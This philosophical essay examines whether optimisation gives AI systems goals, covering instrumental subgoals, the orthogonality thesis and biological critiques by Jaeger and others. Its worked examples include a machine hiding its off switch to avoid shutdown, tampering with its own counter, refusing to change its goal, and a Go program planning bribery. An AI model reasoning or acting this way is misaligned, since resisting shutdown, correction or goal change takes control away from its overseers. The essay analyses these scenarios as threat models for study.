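Suppose a machine's only terminal goal is to collect pebbles. It can pick up one pebble per step by hand, or it can spend three steps fetching a cart and then collect two per step. Over n steps, where n is at least 3, the two plans yield

by hand: n  with the cart: 2(n − 3)

With ten steps available, the machine can collect 14 pebbles with the cart or 10 without it, so a machine that compares the plans will fetch the cart. With four steps, it can collect 2 with the cart or 4 without it, so it won't fetch it. With six steps, both plans yield the same number.

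The designer supplied the value of pebbles, and the machine uses nothing else to compare the plans. She never supplied the goal of fetching a cart, and she may not even have known that there was a cart on the beach.

Self-protection can arise in the same way. Suppose someone plans to switch the machine off after five of its ten steps. It would then get 5 pebbles by hand or 4 with the cart. If it can hide the switch in one step, it can then fetch the cart and collect for the remaining six steps, which yields 12 pebbles. A machine that collected shells would have the same reason to hide the switch.

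The goal the designer supplies also determines which subgoals are useful. If the designer had told the machine to raise the number on its internal pebble counter, its best strategy might be to ignore the beach and tamper with the counter. Omohundro gives a similar warning about a chess robot with an internal tally of games won. He recommends that designers define the goal by what they want to happen in the world.

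Subgoals that are useful to some agents aren't useful to all. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, because it has little further use for that part. But even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources. One that wants only 32 paper clips could make them and then gather more resources to keep rechecking the count.

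The pebble calculation doesn't beg the question, because someone who doubts that optimisation can produce new goals can check the arithmetic without first giving up that doubt. But the calculation assumes a machine that already has a goal and can plan, and so does Omohundro's argument. He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, and says he doesn't care what the goal is or how engineers built the system. His argument, like the coherence arguments, therefore can't be evidence that a trained system will have a goal.

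Fetching a cart is also a rather weak case of setting a goal, much like the taxi driver's decision to avoid the ring road. If the cart loses a wheel, the machine will leave it on the beach. Proponents can fairly say that the machine has a goal nobody supplied, but critics can fairly answer that they were asking about a different kind of goal.

### The orthogonality thesis

Proponents who separate means from ends in this way often also accept the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom defines as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any terminal goal. He pictures intelligence and goals as orthogonal (perpendicular) axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. A highly intelligent agent might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He thinks an AI with that goal would be easier to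 create than one with human values.

"More or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce or how hard it would be to give a machine a particular goal.

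Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He distinguishes this from rationality, which some philosophers take to include having sensible goals. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says the man might still be extremely good at planning, and therefore very intelligent by Bostrom's definition.

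He makes a similar argument about morality. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them.

Bostrom's definition of intelligence makes the thesis nearly true by definition, so the thesis, like Sutton's definition, can't refute someone who thinks that intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having. But Bostrom has a practical reason for his definition. He wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system could be powerful without meeting philosophers' standards of rationality. His predictions would stay the same if we replaced "intelligence" with "planning skill" throughout his paper.

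The orthogonality thesis also gives some support to critics of the scaling argument. If a given level of planning skill is compatible with almost any terminal goal, then something else must determine which goal a system has, such as a designer or the details of its training. So a proponent of the scaling argument who accepts the thesis has nearly agreed with Jebari and Lundborg that greater intelligence doesn't by itself supply new terminal goals.

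### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Two philosophers, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to an argument that many of the same proponents accept:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

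Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up, so a machine that far surpassed people in nearly everything should be able to do this too, which makes the orthogonality thesis look doubtful for such a machine. But if the machine has only instrumental intelligence, they doubt it would be capable enough to escape human control.

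This is a charge of equivocation rather than circularity, like the worry that "general intelligence" changes its meaning in the scaling argument.

The case for the charge of question-begging begins with real chess programs, which play better than any person but contain no knowledge of electricity or opponents. To become dangerous in the way Omohundro describes, a program would have to consider the wider situation, not only chess moves. Müller and Cannon call this changing the frame, where a frame is roughly what an agent treats as relevant to its problem. People do this constantly. An adult playing chess with a small child may reflect that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

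They then imagine a vastly improved Go program and list fourteen thoughts it might have. On the standard view, as they describe it, the program could have four of them, including "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and a plan to rob a bank to bribe its opponent. It could not have the other ten, including the thoughts that stabbing someone hurts them and should be avoided, and that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this division arbitrary and ask why a program that can work out that an off switch is relevant would not also realise that reflecting on its goals is relevant.

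The pebble collector example suggests a non-arbitrary line between things that affect a system's terminal goal and things that don't. The collector considers carts and switches because they affect how many pebbles it gets. It could also consider the tides, the local police and the price of carts, and still judge everything by the number of pebbles. In the same way, a bribe and an off switch affect how many games of Go the program wins. Someone's pain doesn't affect how many games it wins, unless the pain leads people to interfere.

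Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to follow his orders, while the general has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They use her to illustrate general intelligence, but losing a battle to win a war is instrumental reasoning, and her government presumably decided to fight. She would be revising her terminal goal only if she concluded that the war wasn't worth winning.

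Still, people do sometimes reach conclusions of that kind, and Müller and Cannon are right that proponents need to explain why a machine with all our abilities wouldn't reach them too. Müller and Cannon add that they could well be wrong somewhere and that the risk is worth investigating regardless.

### Reflecting on a goal without changing it

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its terminal goal and thinks it sometimes would, but he expects the goal to stay the same.

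Suppose a machine's goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, and someone asks it whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it still judges the alternative by how many paper clips would result. It would make fewer if its goal were to preserve ecosystems, so it keeps its current goal. The pebble collector would reason in the same way about becoming a shell collector. With ten steps left, the change would reduce the number of pebbles it expects to collect from 14 to roughly none.

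Bostrom thinks the reason to preserve one's goals is in a sense more basic than the reason to stay alive. A program that can copy itself doesn't need any particular copy to survive if the others share its goal.

Häggström replies that a thought could be "inaccessible" to the Go program in two senses. The program might be unable to consider the thought, or it might consider it and not conclude that it is true. A superintelligent program could consider anything that people can, but its intelligence would also protect it from false beliefs, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", then killing everyone may well be bad, and the program can know this, but it doesn't care about pleasure and suffering.

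He suggests that people change their goals so readily because they don't know what their terminal goals are, or whether they have any, and try several until one seems to suit them. The machine, in his view, has a definite goal. The nearest human equivalent he can think of is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

A machine might change its goal if three further claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels such an agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute each claim. He is sceptical about the combination but admits that it would defeat most of his argument. He also mentions an intermediate possibility from Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine's goal might shift as it reflects until it reaches one of several stable goals.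 If orthogonality holds, almost every goal is stable, and if the Tall Order holds, only one is.

One of Häggström's replies is circular. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its interest in paper clips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paper clips, but something like making paper clips until it found a worthier aim. He later conceded that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", since it assumes that a machine can have a stable terminal goal, which is part of the theory he is defending.

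Jebari and Lundborg had the same difficulty with machines that only seemed to be specialised. To avoid it, someone would have to identify a machine's terminal goal before the machine reflects, then check whether it still has that goal afterwards. The calculation about paper clips isn't circular, because it depends only on the assumption that the machine judges every change by its present goal. But whether real systems will do that is an empirical question.

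### When a system has reason to change its own goal

Even on the proponents' account, an agent will sometimes serve its current goal best by giving it up. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI kidnaps the paper-clip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paper clip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser calculates that obeying leads to more paper clips, so it rewrites its goal.

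*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a system that has become so poor that it accepts payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make keeping its promises a terminal goal so that others would trust it enough to do business with it. An agent might also delete a part of its goals that took a lot of resources to store and was unlikely to matter.

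Omohundro mentions a case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, that we can adapt to the beach. A thief is thinking of stealing the pebble collector's cart. Once the cart is gone, chasing the thief would only leave the machine with fewer pebbles, so a machine that values only pebbles won't give chase, and a thief who can read its code knows this. But if the machine rewrites itself to value revenge for its own sake and lets the thief see the change, the threat of a chase becomes believable and the cart is safe.

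This case matters more to the dispute about circularity than Omohundro suggests when he treats it as one of a few odd exceptions. Revenge is now a terminal goal for the machine, which would pursue it even if that meant having fewer pebbles. No designer supplied this goal. The machine adopted it for a reason, whereas the maze system's interest in red things arose by accident. This is much closer to what critics mean by goal-setting than fetching a cart is, and it requires only a supplied goal, the ability to plan and the ability to alter one's own code.

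Such cases may not stay rare. Bostrom points out that agents that could openly modify their goals could use this ability to enforce deals with one another. If many of them did business together, they might all have reasons to acquire terminal goals that they didn't start with. But each agent would still be adopting its new goal to serve an earlier one, just as the pebble collector took up revenge only for the sake of its pebbles.

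### Whether a general AI could outgrow its goal

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) thinks a machine could change its terminal goal without being threatened or paid. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance. Totschnig asks whether a machine could be autonomous in Kant's stronger sense of giving itself the law it follows.

He calls the opposing view the finality argument, which has two versions. In one, a rational agent judges every action by its current terminal goal, and changing that goal would make it less likely to be achieved. In the other, a higher goal would have to justify the change, but a terminal goal by definition has no goal above it.

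Totschnig objects that both versions treat a goal as separate from the agent's understanding of the world. He argues that what a goal means depends on that understanding, which develops as the agent learns. In an example he takes from Steve Petersen, a machine has used up all the paper in the world, and all the people who might have clipped it, to make more paper clips. The machine has to work out whether the latest ones are still paper clips, given that nobody can ever use them, before it can decide whether to carry on.

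Designers who specified an alloy, a shape and a size would still face the problem, because technical terms depend on theories too. A metre is the distance that light travels in a vacuum in a certain fraction of a second, and the words "light", "vacuum" and "second" get their meaning from physics. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist had left us money to rid the air of London of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so we would have to either give up or work out what he would have wanted if he had known what we know.

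A defender can reply that the machine still has the goal it was given and has merely understood it better. Totschnig thinks this makes no practical difference, because the machine decides what the goal amounts to. That seems partly right. If the pebble collector found glass worn smooth by the sea, it would have to decide whether the pieces were pebbles, and the designer might never have thought about it. But such decisions could affect only borderline cases and leave the goal otherwise unchanged. Totschnig himself says that any judgement about how far a machine's understanding would shift is speculative.

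His second argument, which he considers incontrovertible, is that a general AI would understand what goals are and know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals it considered valid and drop pointless ones.

Totschnig's argument begs the question because it assumes that a machine that understands justification will also care about it. Someone who accepts orthogonality denies this, and Totschnig gives them no independent reason to believe it. A machine could understand that people expect goals to be justified, predict accurately which goals they will find justified, and still go on making paper clips, just as a person can understand the rules of bridge perfectly and have no wish to play.

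Defenders of the finality argument also assume that a general AI will have one fixed goal by which it judges everything. In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist asked why anyone should expect that. People are the main example we have of general intelligence, and they don't seem to consist of a powerful planner with an unchangeable goal attached.

Totschnig reports that proponents usually answer that if someone abandons a political cause for her family after devoting years to it, the cause was never truly her terminal goal. They add that evolution left her with a jumble of instincts and social influences, whereas engineers can give a machine a clear goal from the start. No apparent change of goal could count against this view, a weakness it shares with Häggström's reply to Lindenfors. The contrast with engineering is also out of date for systems whose parameters nobody wrote, since training might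 leave a network with a similar jumble.

Omohundro has a better answer, which allows for such a jumble. He accepts that designers may leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. But he argues that a system that can improve itself will expect its later versions to make changes too, and will want those changes to serve its present goals. It therefore has a reason to work out what its goals are and state them clearly.

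This explains why a system with fairly definite goals would preserve them, but it is less convincing for a system whose goals conflict. Omohundro asks how a robot that wants to play both chess and draughts should weigh one against the other. If nothing in the robot settles this, it could change itself to value only chess, only draughts or some mix of the two, and neither its existing goals nor its designers would have determined which.

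### Choosing ends and making them more specific

Philosophers have found similar complications in ordinary practical reasoning. In "Choosing Ends" (1994), David Schmidtz discusses what he calls maieutic ends (from the Greek for midwifery), which a person achieves by coming to have other ends. In one of his examples, a teenager called Kate doesn't know what she wants to do with her life, but she wants a career, with the goals that come with it. She settles on becoming a surgeon, goes to medical school and comes to pursue medicine as an end in itself.

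Kate's goal isn't clearly instrumental or terminal. She chose surgery as a way to have a career, so it began as something like an instrumental goal. But once she loves surgery, she won't abandon it just for a different career that would also give her something to do, whereas the pebble collector would abandon its cart for any quicker way to get pebbles. Bostrom describes a similar case, in which people who decide to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children at the time.

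A designer could in principle give a machine a maieutic end, such as finding a project and coming to value it for its own sake. If the machine took up beekeeping, the designer would have chosen that it find a project, but not which one. A critic could object that somebody still supplied the original goal, but Kate presumably didn't choose hers either. The critic could more reasonably doubt that a machine can come to value something the way Kate came to value surgery. That doubt is about what engineers can build, and it doesn't make the proponents' reasoning circular.

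The philosopher Henry Richardson describes how people reason about ends too vague to act on. Suppose a couple want a good wedding. They could have twenty guests in a garden or two hundred in a hotel. Having twenty guests is one version of what they want, rather than a means to it in the way that fetching a cart is a means to getting pebbles. Choosing it therefore makes the end itself more specific.

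The couple have to decide what would make their wedding good, because nobody has decided it already. The new employee whose boss says only "do well here" is instead trying to discover what the boss has in mind, and can get it wrong. A machine with a vague enough goal would be in the couple's position, so the way it filled in the details would supply some of the content of its terminal goal. Totschnig needs this for his point about meaning, and it doesn't depend on his claim that the machine would care about justification.

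### Which objection the distinction answers

One form of the circularity objection is that a system optimised for a single score can have only the goal its designer wrote down. The distinction between instrumental and terminal goals answers this. Nobody has to supply the goal of fetching a cart, hiding a switch or taking revenge on thieves, and the calculations that lead to these goals don't require the machine to have them already.

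Another form of the objection is that the argument explains how a system finds means but not why it has any ends. Proponents concede this. Their example starts with a machine that already values pebbles, and arithmetic about carts can't explain why it does. This doesn't weaken their argument if they claim only that optimisation can produce a system able to achieve many kinds of goals. But if they claim that optimisation explains where goals come from in general, they haven't answered the objection.

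The concession applies only to a system's first goal, because a system may acquire new terminal goals by reasoning from old ones, as Kate did. Training can install that first goal without anybody intending it, as with the maze system's pursuit of red things. Critics who start from biology think that an organism's first goal is to keep itself alive, and that nobody supplied it. Omohundro's robot also aims to keep itself alive, but only for the sake of chess.

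## Checking the comparison with organisms and evolution

The biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that making an AI system larger can't give it goals of its own, because it has the wrong kind of organisation. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An organism continually makes and repairs itself.
2. It therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to go on existing.
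3. An algorithm gets its instructions, its data and its target function (his term for the objective) from people.
4. It therefore has no goals of its own.
5. A system without goals of its own is not an agent.
6. A system that is not an agent can't have general intelligence.
7. Therefore, no algorithm of the present kind can have general intelligence.

### How a cell makes itself

Biologists call this self-manufacture autopoiesis. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working enzymes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The membrane maintains that composition by controlling what enters and leaves, and the cell needs enzymes to make the membrane. If this cycle stops for long, the cell dies.

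A candle flame also keeps itself going by using up energy. Jaeger doesn't count it as an agent, because it doesn't use that energy to build the structures that channel it. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, a 2026 podcast interview, he says that an organism reinvests energy in its own organisation and so gets an internal drive "for free".

Unlike an organism, a program doesn't have to do anything to keep existing. It can sit in storage for ten years and still run as before. Bacterial spores can also lie dormant for years, so the contrast isn't perfect. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, trace all motivation to this difference. They think a system has no reason to act if it can't perish or at least suffer damage.

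An organism also has to pursue its goal. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison, although it has no nervous system and intends nothing. Jaeger treats this as another aspect of agency and says that natural selection produced it through trial and error over many generations.

This makes the step from self-manufacture to having a goal less secure than it looks. Jaeger writes that staying alive is simply what an organism does and that nobody told it to, but nobody told the candle flame to burn either. Saying that the bacterium has a goal seems reasonable mainly because it changes direction when the sugar moves, and by Jaeger's own account, selection gave it that ability.

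A bacterium doesn't choose to value its life, so critics who say that setting a goal means choosing it can't use bacteria as an example. Jaeger requires only that the goal come from the organism's own organisation, not that the organism consciously choose it.

### Whether it matters who supplied the goal

Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes and some autonomy. A self-driving car, for example, selects its own route, but on someone's behalf. He says the same of language models, since people programmed them to complete phrases.

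That describes the objective, but a trained system may learn a different goal. Jaeger answers that designers also set objectives indirectly, through the data. If "from outside" includes everything that training installs, however, proponents can accept his claim, just as they can accept Jebari and Lundborg's.

Suppose a chemist builds an exact copy of a bacterium, molecule by molecule, because she wants it to eat spilled oil. The copy makes and repairs itself as the original does, so on Jaeger's account it should have the goal of staying alive, even though the chemist decided every detail of it. Jaeger's criterion must therefore be whether a system maintains itself, and a system designed for a purpose could meet it.

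His argument therefore differs from the complaint that somebody has to choose the objective. A system with the right organisation could have its own goals even if somebody designed it.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) discusses xenobots, small robots that biologists have built from living cells and that fall somewhere between organisms and machines. Their behaviour comes largely from how the cells organise themselves, whereas a conventional machine normally learns within variables and goals that its designers set. The paper suggests calling xenobots "neomachines" until researchers know whether they are agents. Jaeger predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

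### Engine blocks and coconuts

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, connect goals with a different ability, finding new uses for things. They argue that to choose a goal, a system has to want something, and to want something it must have needs. Its goals then determine which things around it are opportunities or obstacles, which psychologists call affordances. For example, a step is an opportunity to climb for someone who wants to go up.

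Their main example is an engine block, which can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Nobody could list every use in advance, or deduce from the block's use as a paperweight that it can crack coconuts. Roli and his co-authors think an algorithm can only make deductions from categories it already has, so it can't discover a use that those categories don't cover.

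In their view, giving the algorithm a body doesn't help. A robot trying to open a coconut might bump into the engine block and learn that it is hard and sharp. But it wouldn't know that this matters more than the block's ability to slide to the left. It might need several such discoveries in a row, and it would have no sign of progress until the coconut broke.

Roli and colleagues accept that a program could find the solution if it had a list of the block's properties, a rule that breakable things break against sharp corners, and the fact that coconuts are breakable. A person in a garage probably relies on much the same knowledge. Training on text gives a language model many such associations, although nobody writes them out as rules.

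Critics of the argument reply that the data and the training method still implicitly fix the system's categories. If so, any use a machine discovered must have been implicit in what people gave it, so no discovery could count against the claim. The critics could make the claim testable by saying beforehand which uses of a newly invented object a machine trained on certain data could not find.

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* also claims that an AI agent's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so nothing it does comes from "the historicity of internal organization". A comment in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a language model has gigabytes of such history in its learned parameters. This seems right, because two networks of the same design can answer the same question differently if they were trained differently.

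Roli and his co-authors make a stronger argument about the measure of success. Some researchers train walking robots on general measures, such as how well a robot coordinates its movements, instead of on speed. The robot then has no specific task, but people still chose to reward coordination. Proponents can't point to a training run in which nobody chose anything, so they often point to evolution.

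### Goals without a goal-setter

Natural selection has no goals, yet it helped produce animals that look for food, defend their young and, in the case of humans, learn to play music. If a process without goals can produce creatures that have them, a goal doesn't always need somebody to set it.

In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers used evolution to argue that AI is feasible. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight to begin with, so people, who do have foresight, should in principle be able to do the same much faster.

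*The Selfish Machine* argues that if other intelligent beings had designed an alien species, tracing the chain of designers back would almost certainly lead us to natural selection. Similarly, if an engineer builds a robot vacuum cleaner because she wants a cleaner flat, her wish can be traced back to organisms that had no wishes.

Evolution is less useful for predicting how hard it would be to build an intelligent machine. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), point out that arguments like Chalmers's ignore an observation selection effect. Anyone who wonders how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, however rarely that happens.

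Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose there are N = 10¹² planets like Earth, and that intelligent life evolves on each with probability p. The probability that it evolves somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The probability that intelligent life evolves somewhere is almost exactly 1 if p is 1 in 100. It is still almost exactly 1 if p is 1 in 10 billion, because we would expect intelligent life on about 100 planets. In both cases, somebody would find that evolution had produced them. On this reasoning, we can learn almost nothing from our own existence about whether the easy or the hard version is true, just as we can't learn the odds of a lottery by interviewing only the winners.

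Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under one rule, the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. The easy version gives 10¹⁰ intelligent species and the hard one 100, so this rule would favour the easy version by a factor of a hundred million. Shulman and Bostrom explore whether such reasoning can rescue the evolutionary argument.

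Other animals provide some evidence that depends less on our own existence. In a set of slides, Shulman notes that octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent, and that their last common ancestor was something like a flatworm. We didn't descend from octopuses, so we could have existed even if they had never become intelligent. Perhaps human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from such an ancestor. But the last step from a crow's or a chimpanzee's intelligence to ours may be very hard, or the ancestor may have had an unusually extensible nervous system, without which human-level intelligence would not have evolved on Earth.

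The computation needed to repeat evolution's search is another problem. The wiki entry *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports Bostrom and Shulman's estimate that computers would need more than another century of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) to match the computation involved in the whole evolution of intelligence. Engineers would therefore need a more efficient method than selection. They may have one, since the usual update rule for a neural network calculates which way to change each parameter, while mutations are not directed towards improvement.

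These difficulties affect whether and how soon engineers will succeed, but not the claim that a goal can arise without a goal-setter. One case is enough to establish that claim, however lucky it was. Jaeger would agree with it, because he thinks nobody gave organisms their goals, but he denies that selection produced the original goal.

### Whether selection needs organisms first

In the Brain Inspired interview, Jaeger says that natural selection can't begin without some basic agency. Selection favours things that survive and reproduce better than others, so something must already be surviving and reproducing. He thinks the earliest agents must have organised themselves through chemical processes rather than selection. If he is right, goals came before selection, and evolution isn't an example of optimisation producing a goal where there was none.

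In *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution*, the philosopher Denis Walsh argues that evolution arises from what organisms do in the "struggle for life", whereas the standard theory presents it mainly as something that happens to populations of genes. He calls his alternative situated Darwinism. In *Forces, Friction and Fractionation*, a critical review of the book, Buskell and Currie take Walsh's central claim to be that biology is basically about organisms, and that organisms are by nature directed at ends.

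Niche Construction's *The agency of organisms* describes a similar view, on which the activities of organisms largely determine which of them are fitter. For example, a beaver that builds a dam creates a pond where good swimmers do better. On this view the beaver's goals help direct selection, so we can't treat selection as a process without goals that acts on beavers from outside.

This is partly right, since selection can't explain the first thing that copied itself. But something can copy itself without maintaining itself, as one of Roli and colleagues' own examples shows. The digital "organisms" in Avida, a computer simulation of evolution, have no self-manufacturing organisation, yet some have evolved into parasites or predators of others. Roli and colleagues argue that such simulations eventually get stuck and never produce anything truly new. That may be a good argument that open-ended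 evolution requires self-maintenance, but in making it they concede that selection can work without it.

Selection also explains goals that self-maintenance can't. A honeybee that stings a mammal to defend the hive usually dies, so it isn't acting to stay alive. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice in animals by its benefits to offspring, relatives or other members of the species. This explanation relies on selection, so it implies that selection can give an organism a tendency that overrides what he calls its primary goal.

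Training doesn't depend on self-maintenance in the way that early evolution may have. On the young Earth, a chemical system that couldn't maintain itself would have had nothing else to maintain it. Engineers supply a neural network with electricity and copy its parameters from one machine to another, so it can keep changing for months without making any of its own parts. Even if Jaeger is right about the origin of life, it doesn't follow that optimisation can produce goals only in something already alive.

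### Whether selection optimises anything

Jaeger and colleagues point out that no trait makes an organism fit in every environment, and that fitness is always a comparison with other organisms in a particular setting. The comparison changes when those other organisms change. This counts against the common claim that evolution optimises fitness.

Trees competing for light are a good example. In an invented forest where every tree is short, each one leaves 10 seedlings. A single tall tree among them gets more light and leaves 12. But once all the trees are tall, nobody gains any extra light and each tree has to support a long trunk, so each leaves only 8. A short tree in their shade would leave 4. If x is the share of tall trees, the numbers of seedlings might be

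tall: 12 − 4x  short: 10 − 6x  average: 10 − 4x + 2x²

Tall trees always leave more seedlings than short ones, so selection keeps increasing their share, x. As x rises from 0 to 1, the average number of seedlings per tree falls from 10 to 8. Selection, working normally, has therefore left every tree worse off than its ancestors.

If we said that selection maximised the share of tall trees, we would be choosing the measure after seeing the result, as with the robot that gets a point for each left turn. Selection resembles training more closely when the environment is constant and the success of one type doesn't depend on how common the others are, because it then tends to raise average fitness.

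In an ordinary training loop, the objective stays the same. AlphaZero is closer to evolution because it plays against itself, so its opponent keeps improving. But the rules of chess still define a win, and evolving trees have no equivalent rule.

Animals don't show that maximising a fixed score leads to goal-setting, because the score wasn't fixed while they evolved. This weakens the argument from evolution to scaling. But if evolution produced goals without any fixed objective, critics can't say that every process that produces goals must start with an objective that somebody chose.

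Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, adds that natural selection acts on whole bodies, which make themselves and can die. Researchers usually evolve software inside a computer and may connect it to a robot afterwards. To imitate nature more closely, they would have to evolve generations of robot bodies and allow them to be destroyed. He expects that only a process like this would give a machine its own intelligence, because he thinks a tool has only the "derived intelligence" of whoever designs or uses it.

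### Dennett's survival machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) that our own goals are derived too. He asks you to imagine freezing yourself in a capsule so that you can see the twenty-fifth century. Something has to protect the capsule and keep it cold for hundreds of years. A fixed building might run out of power, so you design a robot that can carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger.

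You can't predict what the robot will meet, and other people's robots may compete with it for fuel, so you have to let it make its own plans. It may work with other robots or change its priorities, and some of what it does may not be in your interest.

The biologist Richard Dawkins described people and other animals as survival machines for their genes. Bodies that looked for food and avoided danger passed on more genes, so we inherited those tendencies. Anyone who says the robot's goals are really yours, because they come from your plan to survive, would have to say that our own goals are also derived, because they come from natural selection. Dennett accepts that our goals are derived, but he doesn't think this makes them any less real, so the robot's goals could be real as well.

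The analogy isn't perfect, because you want to survive and your genes don't want anything. Jaeger and colleagues could say that the robot serves someone else's purpose, while an organism serves only its own. They also reject Dennett's "intentional stance", his proposal that we treat something as having beliefs and goals when this helps us predict it. They think this means treating organisms merely *as if* they were agents. The Nature Institute's *Natural Selection and the Purposes of Life* similarly objects to the standard view in biology, that organisms have purposeful features because selection favoured the effects of those features, on the grounds that it leaves no room for an organism's own aims.

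The difference between genes and designers matters less for trained systems. The maze system's designers wanted it to find doors, and the update rule, like genes, has no wishes. So when the system came to pursue red things, it wasn't carrying out anyone's wish. In this respect, its goal resembles ours more than the goals of the robot guarding the capsule do.

Dennett therefore gives critics a reason to accept that a goal can be a system's own even if it came from outside. Proponents would still have to examine any particular machine to establish that it has goals.

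### Whether Jaeger's own argument is circular

Proponents can in turn accuse Jaeger of begging the question. His definition of general intelligence, which he takes from Roitblat, includes reasoning, learning, common sense, coping with ambiguity and "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". On this definition, a system that can't set its own goals lacks general intelligence no matter what else it can do.

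The definition doesn't make the whole argument circular, since Jaeger still has to show that algorithms can't set their own goals. But he partly relies on a definition here too. He uses "machine" to mean a mechanism with a purpose imposed by an external agent. A trained system that developed its own purpose would no longer clearly be a machine in this sense. He also writes that language models are "by definition" programmed to do a specific task.

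Jaeger thinks the design of current AI systems is logically inconsistent with the abilities in question, and he said in the 2026 interview that this is not an empirical argument. If his only reason is that machines by definition have their purposes imposed on them, the argument begs the question against anyone who suspects that training can give a system its own goals.

Bruiger is more open about a similar problem. He proposes defining intelligence in biology as the ability to survive, and says that all living things are "tautologically successful, therefore intelligent". This definition may be useful to biologists, but it can't be used to judge whether a machine could do a scientist's job.

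Jaeger's best defence is that his argument also relies on facts that people can check without deciding what intelligence is. For example, a chemist can find out whether a system makes its own parts, as cells do and data centres don't. Jaeger also concedes that software can imitate the circular organisation of a cell to some extent, so he hasn't ruled out artificial life by definition alone. He thinks the imitation would always be incomplete, partly because of a mathematical argument by the biologist Robert Rosen.

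Roli and colleagues compare Rosen's argument to Kurt Gödel's proof that any suitable, consistent set of rules leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. They add that mathematicians rarely run into such statements. By the same comparison, a program could fail to reproduce everything a cell might do and still be intelligent enough to run a hospital, so proponents don't need a complete copy of an organism.

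Jaeger's argument from biology to intelligence depends on the claim that a system can tell what is relevant only if something is at stake for it. A hungry bird has a reason to notice berries rather than pebbles, and Jaeger expects an algorithm to have no such guide unless people supply one. The claim is testable because it leads him to predict that algorithms will keep failing at badly defined problems, where nobody has decided what matters. If they kept failing at these problems while improving at everything else, someone who doubted the claim would have a reason to change their mind.

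Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against the prediction, since nobody told it the rules. Jaeger could reply that each game is still what he calls a small world. His example is chess, where the rules define every legal move, even though there are astronomically many. In a large world, such as a forest or a family argument, it isn't clear what the options are. The reply is reasonable as long as he doesn't call every problem small after a machine has solved it. He could name a large-world task in advance, such as running a village shop for a year, told only to be useful.

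In the same interview, he also said that AI models had lately been reaching a plateau. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply over the following months, which is a reason to be cautious about his judgement of the trend, though it doesn't refute his argument about organisms.

Jaeger in turn accuses AI researchers of circular reasoning, saying that they train reasoning models on human tasks and are then impressed that the models behave in a more human way. This complaint would be fair if they tested a model only on the answers it had learned. But a student who practises on old exam papers and then passes a new one has shown that the practice worked, and the scaling argument is about whether training works.

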